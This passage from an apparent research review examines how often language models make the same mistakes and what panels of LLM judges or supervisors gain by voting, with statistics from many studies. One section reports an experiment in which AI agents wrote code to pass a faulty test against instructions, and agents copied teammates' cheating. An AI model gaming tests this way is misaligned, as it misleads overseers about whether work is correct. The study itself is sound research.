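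Estimation error may not fully explain the puzzle. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the way researchers usually produce and compare combinations, which leaves their tests with too little power to detect that better weights help. They argue that more efficient estimation, where feasible, avoids the problem. The puzzle also does not always appear: in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), fixed equal weights performed worse than most other methods in simulations and on real weather forecasts.

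Developers of AI panels can often collect more labels, unlike economists, who can't produce more past quarters. Under Elliott and Liao's rule, the loss from estimating weights for nine supervisors is 16% with 50 trusted labels, which strongly favors equal weights. With 1,000 labels the loss is 0.8%, and a developer who finds large differences between supervisors should probably weight them accordingly. However, Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between real panels and simulated independent ones, even with access to the correct answers.

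A simpler option is to drop some supervisors and average the rest. Elliott and Liao studied forecasters with equal error variances and no negative correlations, and looked for the case where a plain average performs worst relative to the best non-negative weights. In that case, the best weights are themselves a plain average of a subset, as in the example where C added nothing to A and B. Wang and colleagues describe a selection method by Lichtendahl and Winkler that removes forecasting models less accurate than a simple benchmark, then excludes pairs whose errors are highly correlated. Choosing the subset still requires trusted labels, and a developer who tries many subsets on a small sample risks picking one that did well by chance.

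## How often language models make the same mistakes, and why

Language models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies build them. When two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they pick the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance, and in most studies the overlap is larger among more accurate models. The reasons are less clear, because shared training data, tempting wrong options and mistakes in the answer key all produce similar patterns of shared errors.

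### Measuring shared error

Agreement when both are wrong measures how often two models give the same answer on the items they both miss. Error correlation doesn't capture this because it treats all wrong answers alike. With four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

Goel and colleagues combine both kinds of overlap in a measure they call CAPA, which stands for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o of a question. Their observed agreement is

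C_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options.

This is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Now let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probability each model gives to the correct option. Two independent models with these averages, each spreading the rest evenly over the wrong options, would agree at the rate

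C_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1−p̄₁)(1−p̄₂) × average of 1/(k−1),

where k is the number of options. Then

CAPA = (C_obs − C_exp) / (1 − C_exp).

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. The maximum is 1. If the models report only answers, the chosen option gets probability 1, and p̄ equals the model's accuracy. The table applies the measures to three imaginary pairs of models that answer four-option questions.

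| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Both right | 81.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.5% | 10% | 30% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1% | 20% | 0% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 60% | 80% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Error correlation | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **CAPA** | **0.04** | **0.32** | **0.66** |

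Pair A has the highest raw agreement, but its models' errors are almost independent. Pairs B and C have the same error correlation, but when both of C's models are wrong, they always give the same wrong answer, so C's CAPA is about twice B's. The rate of agreement when both models are wrong doesn't distinguish A from B, even though B's models fail together much more often than chance would predict.

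One advantage of using probabilities is that if one model gives two options 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, CAPA treats the models as nearly identical, even though their labels are opposite. The drawback is that CAPA also depends on confidence. Two identical models that give the correct option 0.7 on every two-option question have a CAPA of 0, because C_obs and C_exp are both 0.58. Goel and colleagues found the same main trends with other measures, so this dependence on confidence probably doesn't explain their results.

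### Results from hundreds of models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. They then fitted a regression to see which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on wrong answers.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
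|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| The same, if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Difference if the developer is the same | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Difference if the base architecture is the same | +7.6 points | – |
| Difference if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

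On Helm, the models' accuracy matters much more than their developer. Two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. The fitted rate is 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Models of similar size also agree more. These are associations, and the features explain only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm.

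Some pairs of models make such similar mistakes that they probably have a common origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

To study the effect of capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both sets of difficult questions, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. A few models used Mamba instead of the usual transformer architecture, and Goel and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more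 diverse.

Shared mistakes also bias language-model judges. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This is partly because better models tend to be more similar to a good judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

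According to Kim and colleagues, a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects their right answers to questions it gets wrong.

### Correlated forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found even higher correlations between models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. An error was the probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty.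 The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

These figures overstate how alike the models are, because both errors in each pair contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and independently pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, and half the outcomes are "yes". The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's random picks add 0.0625. Their error correlation is 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.80, even though their forecasts are independent. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

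The high correlation does mean that averaging the three forecasts gains little, because averaging can't remove the error caused by an unpredictable outcome. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake than the correlation.

### Newer models

Most of the models in those studies are now old. Audits from 2026 cover newer models, usually with fewer questions or fewer models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

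| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The last column accounts for each model's tendencies in choosing answer letters, such as avoiding D. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet. For Opus, the most capable of the three, a dozen questions are too few to tell.

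*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares judges on RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better of two replies. Frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones (models that anyone can download), but their errors overlapped more. The average error correlation between frontier judges from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. At that correlation, a panel of any size has at most 2.4 effective votes.

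Pairing a frontier judge with an open-weight one gave an error correlation of only 0.07. This may be low partly because the judges have different error rates, which limits how high the correlation can be. If one judge errs on 5% of items and another on 25%, their error correlation can't exceed 0.40, even if the weaker judge repeats all the stronger judge's mistakes. But 0.07 is far below a limit like that, so the two groups do seem to fail on different items.

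A model's errors can be most similar to those of a model from a different company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two judges with the most similar errors were a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google. They both got 124 claims wrong, and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. A smaller Qwen judge differed more from the large one than Gemma did.

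Overlap may be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that excess agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. However, the 2026 models were mostly closed and included three frontier models, while the 2024 models were mostly open and included none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of recency from that of capability.

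Unlike the other studies, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the two best models were less alike than a cluster of weaker ones. It scored ten models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from a standard. Scores in the weaker cluster had an average correlation of 0.90 across tasks, while those of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12. With 62 tasks, the 95% interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, well below 0.90. The different result may be partly because the study measured deviation from a standard, while the others measured right-or-wrong errors.

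### What makes errors differ

The easiest way to get another vote is to ask the same model again. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) sampled up to 30 answers per question from each of 13 open-weight models on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The error correlation between two answers from the same model averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.97. Going from two answers to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test.

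The prompts asked most of these models to answer before explaining. Two models that reasoned first anyway had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the rest. They gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from 30 votes. Repeated sampling may therefore help current reasoning models more than the headline average suggests.

Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes its choice of words more random. The error correlation fell, but the vote was no more accurate, because the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers.

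Repeated sampling helps even less with numerical estimates. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate, and measured errors in orders of magnitude. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%.

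#### New prompts and inputs

Many mistakes persist when a prompt is reworded. Ding's main data came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question, meaning that at least 80% of the answers agreed and at most 30% were right. Only 2.5 students on average tried each question, so this is weaker evidence than 53 prompts per question would be.

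Changing the order of the options had a larger effect. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across all orders on 56% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did so on only 35%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of which answer was there. A preference for certain positions is a common cause of error that a developer can easily remove by showing the options in a different order for each vote. This fits Rosales and Miret's finding that rewording yes-or-no questions helped more than mixing models. For numerical estimates, giving each team member a different prompt also seemed to help, but the improvement was not statistically significant once Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for the number of prompts they had tested.

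#### New random seeds and training histories

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much models disagree when they predict the next piece of text. Their measure is the gain in cross-entropy from combining the models' predictions with a normalised geometric mean. They compared models that differ only in their random starting weights, as well as pairs that differ more in training or design.

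How much models disagree depends heavily on when their training diverges. In experiments with small models that read text one character at a time, a single model was trained partway and then continued in several copies, each with the remaining data in a different order. Copies that split halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than separately trained models. The fitted curve implies a reduction of 82% for copies that split with a tenth of the training left. For models trained separately from the start, varying the data order as well as the starting weights increased disagreement by only about 4%.

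Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with updating all the weights from the same starting point. Supervisors fine-tuned from one base model are therefore likely to share most of their mistakes.

Across families of public models, a tenfold increase in size also reduced disagreement between models by 24% to 37%. Pairs from two generations of Qwen, which differ in more than their random seeds, were at the lower end of that range. But the error that the models share fell even faster in every family, so combining models removed a growing fraction of the avoidable error. The estimate of that fraction depends on how much error no model could avoid, which is hard to know. The finding also concerns next-word prediction by closely related models, so it doesn't contradict the growing overlap that Goel and colleagues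 found in answers to questions.

#### Different developers

Errors overlap much less between different models than between repeated samples from one model. Five models with seven to eight billion parameters, each from a different developer, had an average error correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.78 for repeated samples from one model on the same tests. A pool of five that Fortuna and Bertalanič selected for the accuracy of its vote averaged 0.37. In both pools, the vote was still less accurate than the best member.

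Using a different model matters more than using one from a different developer. In the larger study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families, which agrees with the small effect of developer that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Anyone who chooses supervisors from different companies should check on a labelled sample that their errors differ.

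### When supervisors see one another's work

All of this overlap arises without any contact between the models, and contact can add more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to pass that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams that could read a record of their teammates' submissions, 33% did so in the first round, when the record was still empty.

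The initial rise therefore can't have come from copying. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, so the sentence was a common cause of the agents' errors.

Agents also copied each other's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and seeing it rejected did little to prevent cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These dependencies would remain even with the task and instructions held fixed, so they violate the conditional independence that the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem requires.

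Discussion can also produce agreement without accuracy. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model debate their numerical estimates for three rounds, the spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the error common to all of the model's answers changed by less than 1%. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore record each supervisor's label before the supervisors see one another's.

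### Testing the explanations

How to reduce the overlap in models' errors depends on its cause. Using models trained on different data might help if the cause is shared data, but not if some questions are hard for every current model. If the answer key is wrong, some of the overlap consists of correct answers marked as errors.

#### Difficulty

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. The researchers fitted a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The language models' errors were strongly correlated when the statistical model left out difficulty. Once it was included, most of the excess correlation shrank or disappeared, and for some pairs of language models it became slightly negative.

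This doesn't prove that difficulty is the real cause, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If all the models have learned the same misconception, they all fail the question and the method classifies it as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this problem with 40 random forests trained to predict people's incomes. The forests appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone. Their correlation became visible only when the analysis included other kinds of model that succeeded on items the forests missed.

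They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the items can explain away any correlation. If the hidden property of an item is the full list of which models get it right, then fixing that property makes every result certain, and one model's result gives no further information about another's. Whether correlation counts as excess therefore depends on which properties of an item the researcher chooses to hold fixed.

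Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether models on Helm made the same mistakes because the questions were hard or because the models were similar. The evidence for similarity was clearer among the Hugging Face models, which formed two clusters that matched their origins, such as a common contributor or model family, but not their overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain why capable models are more alike. Kohli's judges also shared more errors than difficulty alone would predict.

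#### Attractive wrong options

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 75% of wrong answers and the others attract 15% and 10%. If two models err independently, they would choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595 when both are wrong. This is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on Helm, so their comparison with random wrong answers can't show that the models have anything in common beyond answering the same questions.

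Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, account for the fact that some questions are hard and some wrong options are tempting. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 questions in biology and psychology. For each pair of models, they estimated each question's difficulty from the other 16 models' failure rate, and identified tempting options from those models' wrong answers. Many pairs still failed together, or chose the same wrong option, more often than this baseline predicted. Some of these pairs came from one family, such as Llama, but others were recent models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

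On separate questions in law and business, judges were more likely to approve wrong answers from models with which they shared more unexplained errors. The rank correlation was about 0.5, and nearly as high on a mathematics test.

The audit detects mistakes that a pair of models shares beyond those common to the other models. If all 18 models had the same misconception, the wrong option would look tempting in general, and their agreement on it would be counted as part of the baseline. The method therefore probably understates the total effect of shared training.

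#### Faulty answer keys

When a question's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong for giving the same answer. This happens more often as models become more accurate, so it can make capable models' mistakes look more alike than they are. Suppose 3% of four-option questions have the wrong key, and two models make real mistakes independently and choose among the wrong options at random. If each model really errs 30% of the time, their answers match on 40% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each really errs 5% of the time, they match on 89%, and CAPA rises from 0.04 to 0.35.

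Many of the models Goel and colleagues studied scored well below 100% on these questions, so errors in the answer keys probably explain little of the trend in that study. Such errors could matter much more for frontier models on easier tests. Ding found signs of them in the science questions, including one where all four models gave the same answer and the key listed another.

The effect of faulty answer keys is hard to measure, as two estimates from the same set of numerical questions show. In their September study, Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 27% of questions on which the models' typical estimate was more than a thousand times too high or too low. The correlation between different models' average errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Some of the removed answers were plainly implausible, such as 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the number of a person's ancestors. But the filter also removes questions on which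 the models are wrong together, so the drop overstates the effect of faulty keys. In their November study, they removed the 5.5% of questions flagged by an audit of the answer key. This changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty keys are a minor cause on this test.

The November study also found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover near one million. For the median model, this bias explained only 17% of the variation in average error from question to question, and the errors of different models remained strongly correlated after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it.

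#### Shared data and distillation

Shared training data could plausibly explain much of what remains, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared. The two correlated at 0.87, as one would expect if the models had learned human biases from human writing. But five subject areas are very few, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

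*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. If the models' errors were independent, each model would have to be wrong about 49% of the time, barely better than guessing, to produce that many unanimous errors. A shared source of misinformation would explain the result, but so would items that are hard for any model or mistakes in the reference data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The possible causes it lists include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't separate them.

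Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is even harder to detect from answers alone. It might explain the near-identical mistakes of text-unicorn and Palmyra, but so might a common base model or the same training data. To reduce this problem, Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, but a company could still have trained its model on a competitor's outputs.

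Experiments that control the training can separate these causes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this for shared training history, so their 63% figure can be read as a causal effect and not just an association. To do the same for data, researchers would train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text, with and without another model's outputs, and compare their mistakes on questions with a carefully checked answer key.

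## What panels of language-model judges gain in practice

Panels of language models usually label items more accurately than their average member, but many do no better than their best member. The most detailed evidence comes from Kohli, who measured how much nine judges gained by voting and estimated how much they would have gained if their errors had been independent.

### Nine judges on four tasks

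The judges were nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli gave them 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided how two sentences are related. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies from RewardBench.

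| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Best judge alone | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Predicted vote, if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| **Condorcet gap** | **22.0 points** | **14.0** | **7.6** | **6.8** |

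The panel was level with its best judge on MNLI and behind it on the other three tasks. The Condorcet gap is Kohli's name for the difference between the predicted accuracy of an independent panel and the real panel's accuracy. For the three inference datasets, Kohli made the prediction in three steps:

1. Sort the items into three equal groups according to how much the 100 people disagreed.
2. Within each group, estimate how often each judge gives each label when a particular label is correct.
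3. For each item, draw nine votes independently at those rates, take the majority, and repeat 10,000 times.

The simulated judges are as accurate as the real ones, favour the same labels and have the same trouble with ambiguous items. They differ only in that their errors are conditionally independent given the correct label and the group.

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If judges with the same error rates had made independent errors across the whole dataset, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and wrong on none. The judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items they all got wrong, so their unanimous verdicts were correct on 290 of 319 items, or 91%. Part of the cause was a shared bias toward answering "contradiction". That wrong answer accounted for half of the 51 failures, although the label was correct for only a sixth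 of the dataset.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the panel with between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. For six of the nine judges, leaving out that judge alone made the panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Claude's. This gain has a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.6 points and is probably partly luck, because it is the largest of nine such differences.

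### What the Condorcet gap measures

The predicted 94% for MNLI is probably higher than the accuracy independent judges would have on these items. Kohli calculated the simulated panel's accuracy separately for each way the votes can split, such as 9–0 or 8–1, and then weighted the results by how often the real panel split that way. The real judges were unanimous on 32% of items, whereas independent judges would rarely be unanimous and would nearly always be right when they were. A simulation without this weighting would still predict an accuracy well above 72%, because the simulated panel is right more than 80% of the time on nearly all the common splits.

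The three groups also measure difficulty coarsely. Items within a group still differ, and those differences correlate errors as a mixture of easy and misleading items does. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, the share of the MNLI gap that difficulty explained rose from 6.8% to 13.5%. Across the datasets, between 66% and 87% of the gap remained. Even ten groups would miss some shared difficulty, because Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among people, so a sentence that is clear to people but misleads models would count as easy.

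A more serious problem is that many of the items have no clear answer. Suppose 45 of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another, 40 say that it does neither, and 15 see a contradiction. Every judge that answers "neither" then counts as wrong, although nearly as many people agree with it as with the official answer. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer, and on 22 of these items no label was chosen by half the people. Some of the correlation is therefore a shared preference for a defensible minority reading. But the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the shortfall.

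*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement with 32 mostly newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger panel had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, so more and newer judges did not help by this measure. The paper then compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, without treating any single label as correct. The 32 judges matched the human shares about as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.7 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. If further judges resembled the existing ones, even an unlimited panel would match the human shares no better than 2.4 to 4.0 people would.

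Kohli also calculated effective votes for people, using ten human labels drawn for each item, and got 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. These correspond to error correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. Kohli takes this as a sign that the problem is specific to language models. However, the comparison favours people because the answer key is their own most common answer. If most people misread a sentence, the misreading becomes the correct label. On AlphaNLI, which has two labels, a randomly chosen person is right at least half the time on every item, so no item can count as misleading for people, though items can for models. The figures show that models share departures from the usual human reading, but not whether people share fewer mistakes about what a sentence actually implies.

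Picking the best judge after seeing the results inflates its measured accuracy only slightly in a test of this size. With 1,000 items, a judge's measured accuracy on MNLI has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An error of that size makes the tie on MNLI uninformative, but it can't explain the 6.5-point lead on SNLI. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

### Panels of unequal and equal members

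Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below four of its members. The best member, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and the weakest scored 57.7%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues interpret as the group collectively knowing the answers but being unable to find them by vote. That figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The number of models that were right on each question matters more, and it was often high, with all 15 right on 31% of the questions.

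The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this is the share that chose the most popular wrong option, questions that only one model missed inflate it, because they count as 100% agreement. Even so, some errors clearly had common causes. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one depended on a court ruling more recent than their training data, so combining the models' answers could not supply the missing information.

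Majority voting was slightly more accurate than the best single method in a study of American city-council meetings. Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide from audio whether each speaker was an official or a member of the public. The model judged each speaker in three ways: with a fixed set of labelled example clips, with clips of people who spoke at about the same time in the meeting, and with the speakers immediately before and after. On 1,761 speakers, these methods were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote 87.7%.

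| Panel | Average member | Best member | Vote | Vote minus average | Vote minus best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges on MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | +4.5 | +0.2 |
| 15 models on Colombian law | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% | +9.7 | −6.2 |
| Three methods on council speakers | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% | +2.2 | +1.0 |

The law panel improved the most on its average member but also fell the furthest below its best member. That member was 16 points above the average, so voting had to gain more than 16 points over the average to beat it. In the council study, the best method was only about one point above the average, so a small gain from voting was enough to beat it.

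If the law panel's 15 models had erred independently, then despite their unequal accuracy, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, well above Gemini's score. Shared errors reduced the gain from voting, and because the models differed so much in accuracy, the remaining gain was too small to lift the majority above Gemini.

The council panel's errors were far from independent too. Three independent methods with the same accuracies would have reached 94.3%, so this panel also fell 6.6 points short. Liu and colleagues found that the other two methods avoided 24% to 30% of each method's errors, which are the errors a vote can correct. The vote beat the best single method by 1.0 point, about 18 speakers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). Liu and colleagues chose the voting rule using the same speakers on which they reported its accuracy,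 but they had settled on majority voting before comparing scores. The vote was 85.0% accurate on the later rounds of labelling, which contained more public comment.

The methods in that study gave one model different evidence about each speaker. Repeating the same request seems to add much less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

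Other recent comparisons between a panel and its best member mostly show little difference. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models answered medical questions, and their vote was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the best model. The vote cost ten times as much. The best possible committee, four models chosen using the correct answers, reached 89.4%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judges on seven sets of items scored against a rubric and found no panel whose median score was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

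A panel can gain more when different members are best at different kinds of question. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a method that combines small models by estimating their reliability from unlabelled answers. The method beat the model with the best overall record by 20 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 1.9 points across all four test sets. The gain on GSM8K was large because that model solved only 57.5% of the problems, while another member solved 74.2%. A developer would have got most of the improvement by using the best model for each subject.

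### Gains over repeated samples of one model

Early support for panels also depended on what researchers compared them with. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli reconciles this with the later negative result by noting that Verga and colleagues did not compare the panel with its best member. A panel can replace one expensive judge and still be less accurate than another judge the developer could have chosen.

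Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared using several models with sampling one model repeatedly. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. One method chose the most common answer among the 12. The other had four models from different developers, including Qwen, solve the problem once each, and used their most common answer to choose among the 12 solutions.

| Problems | Most common answer from Qwen | Choice by four models | Best possible choice |
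|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems (674) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (500) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA, graduate science (198) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The last column counts a problem as solved if any of Qwen's 12 solutions was right. The 20-point gain on AIME amounts to six problems, while the gain on OlympiadBench comes from a much larger sample. Several of these scores are low for models of this generation, so the gains might be smaller if each model ran with its best settings.

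The other models may have been better than Qwen at some of the problems. Liu therefore also compared panels of distinct models with panels of repeated samples, matched for size and average accuracy. The distinct models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME. Average error correlation was 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different developers. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member if the members are very unequal, and considers voting useful when nobody knows which member is strongest.

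Voting worked well on the mathematics problems despite a correlation of 0.47, which is higher than the one Kohli measured. This is probably because models that get a mathematics problem wrong can give different wrong answers, as in the Countdown puzzle, whereas models that are wrong together on a task with two labels always give the same answer.

Liu gives a formula for the worst case, in which all M models choose the same wrong answer. Competence varies from item to item following a beta distribution with mean a, and the variation is just large enough to produce error correlation ρ. When a model is wrong, it chooses one tempting answer with probability s. The probability that all M models choose it is

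sᴹ × P(all M are wrong), where P(all M are wrong) = Π ((1−a)k + j) / (k + j), multiplied over j from 0 to M−1, and k = 1/ρ − 1.

Four models that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.47, are all wrong on 11.4% of items, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If every wrong vote goes to the same answer, as with two labels, the panel is unanimous for a wrong answer on all of that 11.4%. If only half of the wrong votes go to the tempting answer (s = 0.5), the panel unanimously picks that answer on 0.7% of items, even though the error correlation is the same.

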